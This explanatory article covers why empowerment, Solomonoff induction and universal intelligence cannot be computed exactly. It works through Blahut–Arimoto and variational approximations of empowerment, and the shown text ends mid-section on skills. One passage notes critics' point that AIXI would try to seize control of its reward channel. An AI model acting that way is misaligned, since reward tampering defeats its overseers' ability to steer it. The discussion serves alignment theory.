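# Empowerment, Solomonoff induction and universal intelligence: why they cannot be computed exactly, and how their approximations are judged

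## What does it mean that an objective cannot be computed?

An ideal objective is a quantity defined exactly, without regard to how hard it is to compute, as a target or standard for real systems. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want of them, relies on several such ideals, including empowerment, Solomonoff induction and universal intelligence. Nobody can compute any of these exactly for a system of practical size. The reasons differ for each, and so does the sense in which a feasible method can approximate it.

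Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence its own future through its actions. A robot has more empowerment in an open room than in a locked cupboard.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts how a sequence of data will continue. It uses every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, predicts in much the same way and then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

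Shane Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence as a score for agents. It adds up the reward an agent would earn in every environment a program could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments.

### Why define something that nobody can run

Chess is the usual example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton. He reasoned that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position before it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal continuation to the end of the game and working backwards from the results. No computer could run it, but Shannon understood what a machine would have to compute to play chess, which Poe had not. Deep Blue beat the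 world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, and the essay *unbounded analysis*, which tells this history, stresses that the machine needed several further insights.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of alignment, built a research programme on this lesson. MIRI asks whether we could write a program that solves the problem if we had a computer the size of Jupiter. If not, it is probably too early to design a practical approximation, because important concepts are still missing. Hutter and Legg passed this test for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward. They described how to solve any such problem by brute force.

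Because AIXI is defined exactly, nobody could reply that they had meant something else when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its reward. This is partly why *unbounded analysis* calls AIXI a watershed for alignment theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence, while granting that a significant gap separates it from today's practice. One researcher at AIXI Labs, a safety group devoted to the agent, provisionally holds that AIXI is the smallest model in which the alignment problem for superintelligence shows up in full. However, according to *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, researchers in agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, often cite it as a negative example.

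The chess story is a single, favourable case, because everybody already knew the rules of the game. MIRI concedes that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without any formal theory of probability. Mistakes are also easy to miss in definitions that nobody can run. *unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that calculates the effects of its actions "plus a residual term" for anything that might damage its own hardware, with no word on how to calculate the term. The formula looks complete but leaves out the hard part. So an ideal has to be definite enough that some procedure, however slow, would arrive at the answer or at least approach it. Whether such a procedure exists depends on what programs can do at all.

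### Programs that never stop

Alan Turing gave that question an exact form in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for one combination of internal state and scanned symbol, which symbol the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states that alternates between printing 0 and 1 forever.

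Turing's definition deliberately gives the machine an endless tape and unlimited time, so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because memory ran out. A computable function may therefore need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. A proof that no Turing machine can compute a function applies to every computer that anyone could build, provided that Turing machines can carry out everything one could reasonably call computation. This assumption, the Church–Turing thesis, cannot be proved, but nobody has found a counterexample.

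A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. Its tape holds a description of the other machine's rules and that machine's input, and it follows those rules one step at a time. Because a program can be written as text, it can be given as input to another program or to itself.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. If a program H could always decide this correctly, one could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such program exists.

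The proof shows that no single method works for all programs, but some individual cases can still be settled. For instance, software tools have established that certain Windows driver routines always finish. Running a program until it stops shows that it halts, but if it is still running after a year, it may or may not stop later. This asymmetry recurs in everything below.

### The shortest program

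Solomonoff induction and universal intelligence both base their measure of simplicity on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string on a chosen universal Turing machine. A string is a finite sequence of zeros and ones, and $C(x)$ is the complexity of the string $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

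The choice of machine changes the result by at most a constant. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, explains this with self-extracting archives, files that contain their own unpacking program. To switch to a different programming language, one can put an interpreter for it in front of the program. This adds the length of the interpreter to the total, whatever the string. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but for a string of a few bits it can be much larger than the quantity being measured.

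Running all programs in order of length until one prints $x$ is not a reliable way to find $C(x)$, because some programs never halt and no general method can identify them in advance. This rules out only one way of computing $C(x)$, but a separate argument shows that no algorithm can compute it for every $x$.

Suppose that a program one million bits long could compute the complexity of every string. A search program built around it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds two million bits. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs are two million bits or shorter. If the search adds 1,000 bits of code and 21 bits to write down the number two million, the whole program is 1,001,021 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction, so the complexity program cannot exist.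 The same argument rules out a complexity program of any length, because writing down a threshold of $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, and for large enough $n$ the search program is always shorter than $n$. Shen calls this a formal version of the Berry paradox about "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that itself has exactly twelve English words.

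And yet one can close in on $C(x)$ from above. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, sets out the procedure:

1. Start from the program that simply contains $x$ and prints it. Its length, slightly more than that of $x$, is the first estimate.
2. Run every program up to that length for $t$ steps, and note the shortest one that has printed $x$ and stopped.
3. Raise $t$ and repeat.

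The estimate never rises, and it reaches $C(x)$ after a finite number of rounds. But no program can tell in general when this has happened, because such a program could be used to compute $C(x)$, which is uncomputable.

Fixing the number of steps doesn't limit the error either. No machine can print a million zeros in 1,000 steps, so after 1,000 steps the estimate for that string is still near a million, although the true value is tiny. For any fixed number of steps, the same happens with infinitely many strings. Lower bounds are even more limited. Shen proves that a program that outputs guaranteed lower bounds on complexity can never certify more than some fixed number of bits. The same limit applies to mathematical proof. If you toss a coin a million times, the complexity of the resulting sequence almost certainly exceeds 100,000 bits, but by Shen's rough estimate of the limit, no proof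 in ordinary set theory could establish this.

Practical estimates therefore depend on assumptions about the data. A file's compressed size plus the length of the unpacking program is an upper bound on its complexity, but the bound is close only if the compressor can detect the file's regularities. Compressors find no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program prints them. Vitányi is willing to assume that natural data contain no such hidden regularities. He is much more critical of a popular rival method, which runs many small Turing machines, counts how often each string comes out, and converts the frequency into a complexity. The theorem behind the conversion holds only up to a constant, which he puts at well over 100 bits, while the experiments concern complexities below about 20 bits. He is more favorable toward methods that narrow the question first. For example, if the data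 come from a suitably restricted class of sources, the chance that certain computable estimates are wrong by more than $k$ bits falls exponentially with $k$.

### A ladder of computability

Computability theorists classify uncomputable quantities by what a program can still compute about them. In practice, the classes differ in what a user knows about the quantity after stopping the program early.

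| Rung | What some program can do | Example | What the user knows on stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | Give the answer to any requested precision, then halt | The number π | The value, within a known error |
| Lower semicomputable | Produce estimates that only rise towards the answer | A function that is 1 if a program halts and 0 if it does not | A floor under the true value |
| Upper semicomputable | Produce estimates that only fall towards the answer | The complexity $C(x)$ | A ceiling over the true value |
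| Limit computable | Produce estimates that eventually settle on the answer | The difference $C(x) - C(y)$ | A provisional guess, with no error bar and no direction |
| Beyond | Nothing that settles in every case | Whether a program goes on printing for ever | Nothing reliable, even after any amount of waiting |

In the halting example, the estimate stays at 0 while the program runs and jumps to 1 if it stops. For the difference between two complexities, both estimates keep falling, so their difference can move up or down, and the user cannot tell which way it will move next. Predictions by Solomonoff induction behave the same way. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the weight the method gives to any one string is lower semicomputable. A prediction is the ratio of two such weights, and the estimates of both keep rising,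 so the prediction is only limit computable.

Some objectives lie beyond the limit-computable rung. An observer trying to tell whether a program will print for ever might bet that it has stopped for good whenever it pauses, and that it will go on whenever a new digit appears. If the program prints for ever but with longer and longer pauses, the bets never settle. A cleverer rule may cope with that program, but every rule fails on some other one. A variant of Solomonoff's method that counts only programs with endless output runs into this difficulty, at least on some universal machines. AIXI in its original form is not limit-computable either.

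A limit-computable quantity has an anytime algorithm, meaning one that the user can interrupt at any moment and still get an answer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal for a perfect agent must be at least limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. That seems right as a minimum, but it is a weak requirement, because the wait for good estimates can be longer than any program could predict. The Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest run among all $n$-state Turing machines that eventually halt, grows faster than every computable function. Anyone who could calculate it could solve the halting problem, because they would know how long to wait before giving up on a program.

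### Cost and missing knowledge

The ladder ignores how much computation a problem takes. If a chess game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, Shannon's tree of continuations is finite and perfect play is computable. But with about 30 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead for both sides means examining $30^{20}$ lines of play, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. Such a problem is called intractable, because a program could solve it in principle but the computation required grows too fast to be practical.

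In practice, a problem that is computable but needs too many steps can be as far out of reach as an uncomputable one. A real computer has finite memory, so without outside input it must eventually halt or return to an earlier configuration, and a larger machine could in principle work out which. But a computer with a million bits of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits, so its halting problem can be infeasible to solve even though it is computable.

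Small changes to a problem can make it intractable or even uncomputable, as the planning results collected by Leike and Hutter show. When an agent knows the rules of its world and can see its complete state, the time needed to find the best plan grows only polynomially with the size of the world. If part of the state is hidden, even deciding whether some plan beats a given score over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. If the number of steps is also unlimited, no program can solve the problem in general.

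Some objectives cannot be calculated because necessary information is missing, and more computing power would not supply it. MIRI asks how one would program the Jupiter-sized computer to make as much diamond as possible. The brute-force method would treat every program as a hypothesis about the world and keep those that fit the observations. But each hypothesis is a black box that outputs predicted sensory data, and nothing in it is marked as a carbon atom, so there is no way to count the diamond. Any robot that has to calculate its own influence on the future faces a more ordinary version of this problem, because the calculation requires knowing what each action leads to. A programmer can read this from the code of a simulated grid, but in a kitchen someone has to find it out.

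These problems have different remedies. Faster machines, better search and sampling help with intractable problems, as they did in chess, but they do not make an uncomputable quantity computable. That requires changing the question, for example by accepting a bound from one side or admitting only programs that are certain to halt within a set time. When the world model is missing, it has to be learned from observation, and even an exact calculation then inherits any errors in the learned model. Solomonoff induction needs no world model from outside because it weighs every computable one, but this generality makes it uncomputable. Empowerment in a small world with known rules is computable, and the difficulty is the amount of computation required.

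## Can exact empowerment be computed?

Exact empowerment can be computed when the world is small, the horizon is a fixed number of steps, and the probability of every outcome is known. A longer horizon or a more complex world soon requires too much computation, and with an endless horizon some versions of empowerment cannot be computed by any general program.

### An agent's actions as a message

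Empowerment comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has three. The general formula for this uncertainty, called entropy, is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of outcome $y$. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average:

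$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose that $X$ is a message and $Y$ is what the receiver gets. A channel is a table that gives the probability of each $Y$ for each $X$. The mutual information depends on the channel and also on how often the sender uses each message, since someone who always sends the same message conveys nothing. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best possible set of frequencies:

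$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated an agent's actions as the message and its later sensor reading as what the receiver gets. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s).$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the actions and $S_n$ is the sensor reading after the last action. The definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent picks the whole sequence in advance without using sensor readings along the way. Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do from $s$, regardless of what it actually does.

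In one example, an agent on an open grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. Two steps give $5^2 = 25$ action sequences, but many of them end in the same place, so only 13 cells are reachable. Nothing here is random, so the action sequence determines where the agent ends up. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that empowerment in such a world is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In the open, this is $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. In a corner, the walls leave only six reachable cells, and empowerment falls to $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits.

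An agent that picks among the 25 sequences at random achieves a mutual information of 3.54 bits, less than the maximum of 3.70. The outcomes are not equally likely, because five of the sequences lead back to the starting cell and only one leads to each of the farthest cells. Researchers now often call the maximum "potential empowerment" and the mutual information for a particular way of acting "effective empowerment".

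The result also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment on the grid with and without a box. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits everywhere. If it can push the box and see where the box is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because ending in the same cell with the box in a different place counts as a different outcome. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere. A state's empowerment is therefore defined only for a specified sensor, set of actions and horizon.

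Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each with its own lamp. Pressing a button lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp 10% of the time. If the agent uses both buttons equally, the lamps have one bit of entropy. Knowing which button was pressed still leaves $0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} + 0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} = 0.47$ bits of uncertainty about which lamp lights, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate therefore removes almost half of the agent's empowerment. At a 50% error rate, empowerment is zero because the choice of button no longer affects which lamp lights.

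### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With noise, counting outcomes no longer works, and computing empowerment means finding the best probabilities for the action sequences. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method for this in 1972. It needs the full table of probabilities $p(s\mid a)$, where $a$ is now a whole action sequence and $s$ is the final reading.

1. Give every sequence the same probability.
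2. Work out the overall probability $q(s)$ of each outcome under the current mix of sequences.
3. Score each sequence by how much its own outcomes differ from that overall pattern: $D_a = \sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{q(s)}$.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by $2^{D_a}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. Return to step 2, unless the answer is already precise enough.

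Sequences with distinctive results become more likely, and sequences that merely duplicate the results of others become less so.

The scores also limit how far the current mix can be from the capacity. Their average, weighted by the current probabilities, is the mutual information that the current mix achieves, so the capacity is at least that high. The capacity is also no higher than the highest single score, because scoring any other mix's sequences against the current $q(s)$ instead of its own outcome probabilities can only raise their average, and an average never exceeds the highest score.

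For example, suppose a robot can either wait or push a stiff door, which opens half the time when pushed. In the first round the robot does each with probability one half, so the door ends up open a quarter of the time. Waiting scores 0.415 and pushing scores 0.208, which puts the capacity between 0.311 and 0.415 bits. The second round narrows this to between 0.317 and 0.381, and the third to between 0.320 and 0.359. The true value is $\log_2\frac{5}{4} = 0.322$ bits, which the robot achieves by pushing two times in five, when both scores equal the capacity. In general, a mix is optimal exactly when every input in use has a score equal to the capacity and no unused input scores more (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024, *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*).

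These two bounds certify the answer. Rubinstein and Con (2023), in *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds on the Capacity*, stop when no input's probability grows by more than a factor of $2^{a}$ in a round, which guarantees a result within $a$ bits of the capacity. Salge and colleagues give a weaker rule for empowerment, which is to stop when the estimate changes by less than some threshold between rounds. On certain channels the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of rounds, so a change of a millionth of a bit per round can leave an error of around a thousandth of a bit. Checking the upper bound as well provides a guarantee, and it takes almost no extra computation because the algorithm has already calculated the scores.

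For $m$ inputs and an error of $\varepsilon$ bits, Fasoulakis and colleagues rederive a standard upper limit of about $\log_2(m)/\varepsilon$ rounds. With 25 sequences and an error of a thousandth of a bit, that is fewer than 5,000 passes over a table of 25 rows and 13 columns, which is trivial for any computer.

Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* that the capacity of a noisy one-bit channel is usually a transcendental number, even when the error rate is a simple fraction. Its digits never end, so a program can compute it "exactly" only in the sense that it can compute π, to whatever precision is requested.

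The same paper also proves that no program can find the best input probabilities for every channel, or even approximate them within a guaranteed error. Suppose that one action always turns on a lamp and two others always leave it off. The capacity is one bit, and the agent can divide its use of the two "off" actions however it likes. But if one of them has a tiny chance of turning the lamp on by mistake, the only optimal mix leaves that action out. To choose correctly, a program would have to know whether that chance is exactly zero, which no finite number of decimal places can confirm. The capacity barely changes, so empowerment still works as a score for states. The result matters only to someone who wants to use the maximising probabilities to guide action.

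### Where the cost comes from

The obstacle is the size of the table, not the number of rounds. The table needs a row for each action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions and 20 steps, there are $5^{20}$ sequences, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. On the open grid they lead to at most 841 cells, so the table would take up roughly 640 petabytes at eight bytes per entry.

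Rubinstein and Con ran into this limit with a channel that loses bits. A table for 25-bit inputs and 12-bit outputs would have needed a terabyte of memory, so they recalculated entries as needed instead of storing them all, and compressed tables that were mostly zeros. This let them handle larger cases than anyone had before, but not vastly larger ones. An agent with five actions that looks 11 steps ahead already has more possible action sequences than there are 25-bit strings.

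Without noise, a program doesn't have to list the sequences. It can start from the agent's cell, mark every neighbour the agent can reach, then mark their neighbours, and count the marked cells after 20 rounds. The 20-step empowerment of an open grid is $\log_2 841 = 9.72$ bits, which a laptop can compute immediately. This shortcut fails with noise because two sequences can lead to the same cells with different probabilities. Klyubin and colleagues note that sequences with identical outcome probabilities can share a row, which helps in worlds with a lot of symmetry. The straightforward method has to go through $5^{20}$ sequences, but that doesn't prove that every exact method must be slow.

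A long horizon is also not always worth the extra computation. Salge and colleagues observe that in a maze of 100 cells, an agent looking 100 steps ahead can reach any cell from any other. Every cell then has the same empowerment, $\log_2 100$, so the measure no longer gives a reason to prefer one cell to another.

In a closed-loop version, the agent can react to what it sees, so the message is a plan that specifies an action for each possible reading. If the sensor can show any of five readings after each step, a two-step plan consists of a first action and a second action for each reading. That gives $5 \times 5^5 = 15{,}625$ plans instead of 25 sequences. For three steps there are $5^{31}$ plans, more than $10^{21}$. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation, and most early work left it out.

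All this gives the empowerment of a single state, but an agent that seeks empowerment has to compare states, so it must solve the problem again for each one it might reach. A room with 30 on/off switches has over a billion states even if nothing else can change. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that standard algorithms can handle worlds small enough to write out as a table, but that Blahut–Arimoto cannot solve high-dimensional ones exactly. Practical systems therefore use learned estimates.

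### Continuous worlds and unknown odds

A robot arm can stop at any angle, which creates a problem that faster computers would not solve. If an agent could set a dial to any real number and read it back perfectly, its empowerment would be infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits and can store any amount of information. Real equipment always has some noise, but a deterministic simulation has none. Salge and colleagues warn that in such a simulation, empowerment in every state can rise to the logarithm of the number of action sequences, which makes the measure meaningless.

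Researchers usually keep the capacity finite by adding noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, adds random error to the agent's sensor. The result then depends on how much noise the researcher chose, so there is no single correct value to compute unless the noise level comes from measurements of a real sensor. An agent that can place an object anywhere along a metre-long rail has about 100 distinguishable options, or 6.6 bits, if its sensor resolves centimetres, and about 1,000, or 10 bits, if it resolves millimetres.

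Even with the noise fixed, the sum in step 3 of the algorithm becomes an integral over all possible outcomes, and there is no general formula for the capacity. Dividing the continuous range into bins makes the ordinary algorithm usable but can create differences that do not exist. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line, with positions rounded to whole numbers. The agent seems to have a choice between two outcomes at 1.5 but only one possible outcome at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. Finer bins reduce this effect but enlarge the table. Drawing random samples avoids bins, but Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, judged this method too slow for typical applications.

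All these methods also need the probabilities in the table, which a robot in a kitchen has to estimate. If it tries each noisy action only once or twice, every action may seem to have its own result, which would make the empowerment estimate far too high. The robot can also mistake correlation for influence. If it opens the blinds only at dawn, it will find that opening them predicts daylight, although it has no influence on the sun. To measure its influence, it has to choose actions independently of what is already happening. Salge and colleagues build this into their definition by requiring interventions instead of observed correlations. Blahut–Arimoto's guarantee still holds when the probabilities are estimated, but only for the capacity of the estimated table.

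### Channels with an internal state

None of these difficulties makes empowerment uncomputable in the sense that Kolmogorov complexity is. Some results about communication channels come closer to showing uncomputability of that kind. Blahut–Arimoto applies to memoryless channels, which follow the same table of probabilities every time. The channel in the $n$-step definition is memoryless because it treats a whole action sequence as one input and always starts from the same state $s$. A finite-state channel has an internal condition that carries over from one use to the next and affects the output. Its capacity is the highest number of bits per step that a sender can convey reliably over an endless run.

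*Shannon Meets Turing* (Boche, Schaefer and Poor, 2020) proves that no program can compute this capacity for every finite-state channel, even with only two inputs, two outputs and two states. An earlier proof by other researchers needed at least ten inputs and 62 states. For some margins of error, no program can guarantee even an approximation.

The proof uses a link that carries one bit per step and is either clear or noisy. When clear, it delivers each bit intact, and when noisy, it flips each bit with a fixed probability, say 10%. After every step, the link switches condition with probability $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the link never switches, so its capacity is 1 bit per step if it starts clear and 0.53 if it starts noisy. If $\lambda$ is even slightly above zero, the link eventually spends half its time in each condition, and its capacity is the same from both starts. The difference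 between the two capacities therefore drops from 0.47 bits per step to zero as soon as $\lambda$ is positive.

For any computer program, let $\lambda$ be $2^{-t}$ if the program halts after $t$ steps and zero if it never halts. We can calculate $\lambda$ to any precision by running the program for long enough. If it is still running after 50 steps, $\lambda$ is less than $2^{-50}$. But a method that gave both capacities to within a tenth of a bit would show whether $\lambda$ is exactly zero, and so whether the program ever halts, which no method can determine for all programs.

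The proof relies on an endless run and on a probability that a program can only read digit by digit. If $\lambda$ were given as an exact fraction, a program could check whether it was zero, and this proof would fail. That doesn't settle whether every channel with fractional probabilities has a computable capacity. An agent that acts for 1,000 steps would almost certainly not notice the difference between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 10^{-30}$. Boche and colleagues note that the capacity for any fixed number of steps is computable.

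The capacity can also be computed for some endless runs. If the effect of the starting state fades with time, as it does whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, a program can calculate lower and upper bounds on the capacity from longer and longer finite runs, and stop when the bounds are close enough. With two states, the correction for the unknown start is one bit divided by the number of steps, so reducing it to a thousandth of a bit takes runs of 1,000 steps. There are $2^{1{,}000}$ possible inputs of that length, so the capacity is computable but intractable.

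*Capacity of Finite State Channels with Feedback* (Grigorescu, Boche and colleagues, 2022) extends the negative result to senders who see each output before choosing the next input. This setting is the closest match to an agent that reacts to what it observes.

### Which versions of empowerment are uncomputable?

These theorems concern communication, so applying them to agents requires a further inference. In the table, the world is finite and its probabilities are known, except in the last row, where the world can be any program.

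| Version of empowerment | Can one program compute it in every case? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps, actions chosen in advance | Yes | Blahut–Arimoto |
| Fixed number of steps, agent reacts to its sensor | Yes | Inference: the list of possible plans is finite |
| Fixed number of steps, part of the state hidden | Yes | Inference: averaging over the hidden part gives an ordinary table |
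| Endless horizon, distant steps count for less | Yes | Inference: a program can cut off the distant steps with a known error |
| Endless horizon, bits per step | No | Inference from the theorems on finite-state channels |
| Endless horizon, any program as the world | No | Inference from the halting problem |

Whether empowerment is computable therefore depends on which version is meant. Klyubin and colleagues' definition is computable in any finite world with known probabilities. The channel theorems would not apply to it even if the horizon grew without limit, because it uses only the final sensor reading. With 100 possible readings, the total can never exceed about 6.6 bits, so the number of bits per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.

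The theorems apply to versions of empowerment that count everything the agent observes along the way and average it over an endless future. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a measure that also counts the whole trajectory and lets the person whose power it measures react at each step, but it is computable because it stops after a fixed number of steps. In the two-state link, the agent's long-run capacity would still jump when $\lambda$ left zero even if the agent could see whether the link was clear or noisy, so hidden state does not cause the problem there. Planning over an unlimited horizon, by contrast, is uncomputable because of hidden state.

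Discounting is another way to handle an endless horizon. Ji and colleagues measure influence over the state at a randomly chosen future time, with later times less likely. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries less than 1/20,000 of the total weight. A program could ignore those later steps and state how large an error this might cause, but the remaining 1,000 would still be far too many for an exact calculation.

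The result in the last row of the table can be proved without channel theory. Suppose a world has one button and one lamp. Pressing the button starts a computer program, which runs one step at a time, and the lamp lights up if the program halts. If the program halts, the agent can decide whether the lamp will ever light, and so has one bit of empowerment over the unlimited future; otherwise, pressing the button has no visible effect, and the agent has zero empowerment. A method that computed empowerment for all such worlds would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. But over a fixed horizon of $n$ steps, one can compute empowerment by running the program for $n$ steps and checking whether the lamp lights.

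## What do practical methods compute in place of empowerment?

Practical methods compute the exact empowerment of a simplified model of the world, a lower bound on the true value, an upper bound on it, or a proxy. A proxy should rise and fall with empowerment, but there is no proven limit on its error. A lower bound of three bits shows that an agent has at least that much influence, but only an upper bound could show that it has little. A proxy can show neither, though it may still rank states correctly.

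### Linear worlds with Gaussian noise

In their 2012 work on continuous worlds, Salge, Glackin and Polani assumed that, near the current state, the outcome is a linear function of the action sequence plus Gaussian noise, random error that follows a bell curve:

$$S' = GA + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix $G$ gives how much each outcome variable changes when the agent slightly changes one of its actions. The method also limits the average size of the actions, because actions of unlimited size could carry unlimited information. Engineers call this limit the power budget.

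Information theory has an exact solution for such a channel. A change of coordinates splits it into separate one-dimensional links. If the noise has a variance of one, a link with gain $g$ and power $P$ carries $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+g^2P)$ bits, and the best plan gives more power to the stronger links. Suppose two motors with gains of three and one move a table, and their total power is limited to two. The best split gives 1.44 to the strong motor and 0.56 to the weak one, for a total of 2.22 bits. Giving all the power to the strong motor would yield 2.12 bits.

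A longer horizon only adds columns to $G$, so the calculation avoids the exponential growth that makes the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm impractical. But the result is exact only for the linear model, and the true empowerment can be higher or lower. When a robot stands near a wall, the linear model omits the wall, so the estimate is too high. If small pushes on a stuck door do nothing but a hard push would open it, the model gives the robot no influence over the door, so the estimate is too low.

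Ruihan Zhao and colleagues published a learned version, LatentGCE, in 2021. It uses neural networks to translate states and action sequences into new coordinates where a linear model fits better, and applies the formula there. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues tried LatentGCE on a pendulum and on a ball in a box. It correctly gave the highest values to the upright pendulum and to the centre of the box, though they show only one training run for each. They identify as a weakness that the training data must cover the action sequences available in high-empowerment regions. This becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

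### Guessing the action from its result

In 2015 Mohamed and Rezende, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, took a different route, based on a bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov had derived in 2003. It starts from the mutual information between an action sequence $A$ and the final state $S'$:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s).$$

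The agent chooses its own action probabilities, so the first term is easy to calculate. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the result is known:

$$H(A\mid S',s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(a\mid s',s)].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what actually happens, and $p(a\mid s',s)$ is the true probability that the agent used sequence $a$, given where it ended up. Nobody knows this probability without a full model of the world. The method therefore trains a neural network, the decoder, to guess the actions from the result, and uses its probabilities $q(a\mid s',s)$ instead. This substitution changes the average by a known kind of amount:

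$$-\mathbb{E}[\log q(a\mid s',s)] = H(A\mid S',s) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is never negative. The decoder can therefore only overstate the remaining uncertainty, and so

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\geq\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(a\mid s',s)].$$

The gap between the two sides is exactly the average divergence, which is zero for a perfect decoder.

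The agent with two buttons and two lamps has a true empowerment of 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%. A decoder that assigns 80% probability to the matching button gives a lower bound of 0.48 bits. A decoder that assigns 99% gives only 0.32 bits, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. The bound also falls short if the agent does not use the best mix of actions.

The method can estimate the averages by letting the agent act and recording what happens, without knowing any transition probabilities. But the inequality is guaranteed only for the true averages. A decoder that has memorised its training examples predicts them almost perfectly, so a bound computed from those examples can exceed the true value.

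Mohamed and Rezende's final estimate is also only a proxy for the bound. For a given decoder, the best mix of actions has a known formula, and the bound for that mix is the logarithm of a sum over every action sequence. The sum has too many terms to compute, so another network learns to predict its logarithm by regression. Its prediction can be higher or lower than the bound.

The method worked well where its estimates could be checked against exact values. Mohamed and Rezende tested it in worlds with at most 400 states, using an agent that looked five steps ahead and saw only 20-by-20-pixel images. In a world of two rooms, the estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in the values from Blahut–Arimoto, and the exact and approximate maps matched in all three layouts they compared. The method also ran in worlds too large for an exact calculation, including a maze in which the agent walled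 itself off from flowing lava.

The method did less well when Ji and colleagues later rebuilt it. It failed to find the best states of the pendulum and the ball, and its training was unstable in larger simulations. In those simulations, its estimates were very large at the start of training. An untrained decoder should give a low bound, so these values were probably not lower bounds. No public code existed, so part of the failure may be due to the reconstruction.

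### Skills, and two kinds of empowerment

Newer methods have largely replaced the action sequence with a skill, a way of behaving that can react to events. A single policy, or rule for choosing actions, takes a random code $Z$ as an extra input that selects the skill. One code might make a simulated robot walk east and another make it walk north.

For skills, effective empowerment becomes the mutual information between the code and a later state $S_+$ under one particular policy $\pi$, and potential empowerment is its maximum over all policies:

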